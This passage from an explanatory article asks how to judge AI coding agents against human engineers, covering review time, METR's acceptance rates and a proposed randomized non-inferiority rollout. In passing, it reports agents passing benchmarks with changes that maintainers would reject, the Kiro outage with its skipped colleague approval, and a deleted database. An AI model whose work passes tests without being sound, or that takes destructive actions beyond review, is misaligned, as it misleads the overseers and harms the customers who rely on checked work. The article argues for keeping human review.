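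Review also takes time, and an agent can produce changes much faster than people can read them. In METR's experiment, project maintainers accepted 39% of AI changes that had passed the tests and 68% of human changes. At those rates, a maintainer would review about 2.6 AI changes for each one accepted, compared with 1.5 human changes. Today's agents may need less reviewing, but a company estimating how much time its engineers save on writing code should subtract the time they spend on review.

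A reviewer may also find an agent's code harder to judge. A human author can explain why an odd line is there, often even months later, but when an agent wrote the code, the reviewer may be the first person to think about the change. A second AI could review it, but if it shares the first one's blind spots, it will miss many of the bugs.

The Kiro outage shows why a comparison with human work should include the reviewer. If such changes normally needed a colleague's approval, as employees said, the AI should be compared with an engineer whose work somebody else checked.

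### What production records would have to show

None of the studies of AI-written code described earlier shows whether a company has more defects after adopting agents than it would have had without them.

A simple comparison of the months before and after adoption wouldn't settle it either. The company may have launched a new product or dismissed half its testers in the same month. It would learn more from a phased rollout that gives the agent to some randomly chosen teams first. For every change, it could record:

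- serious bugs that engineers trace back to it within, say, 90 days, and the damage they caused;
- the hours that people spent reviewing and repairing it;
- whether the team had to undo it.

Security flaws need a separate check, because a flaw that nobody has exploited won't appear in the incident log. Independent testers could examine a random sample of changes from both groups without knowing which ones an agent wrote.

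The company could then apply a non-inferiority margin, as the Swedish researchers did. Suppose the old process lets through two serious bugs per 100 changes and the company would accept 20% more. If the agent is exactly as good as the old process, each group needs about 230 serious bugs, or 11,600 changes, for a 50% chance of passing, and roughly twice as many to be reasonably sure. The company would need even more if bugs cluster in particular teams. A large software company could collect that many changes in a few months, which makes this a much easier experiment than MASAI. Disasters such as a deleted database are too rare for this experiment to measure, so the company would still need access limits and backups to deal with them.

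Comparisons with humans have more often led software companies to trust agents too much than too little. Agents passed benchmarks with changes that maintainers would have rejected, and even experienced developers thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Some security tests underrate agents, because researchers built them from tasks on which a programmer had already failed. But a company that relies on a pessimistic benchmark loses little if it keeps a reviewer for a few months longer than necessary. Removing the reviewer because an agent writes code as well as one engineer is the more expensive mistake, since customers were relying on both the engineer who wrote the code and the one who reviewed it.
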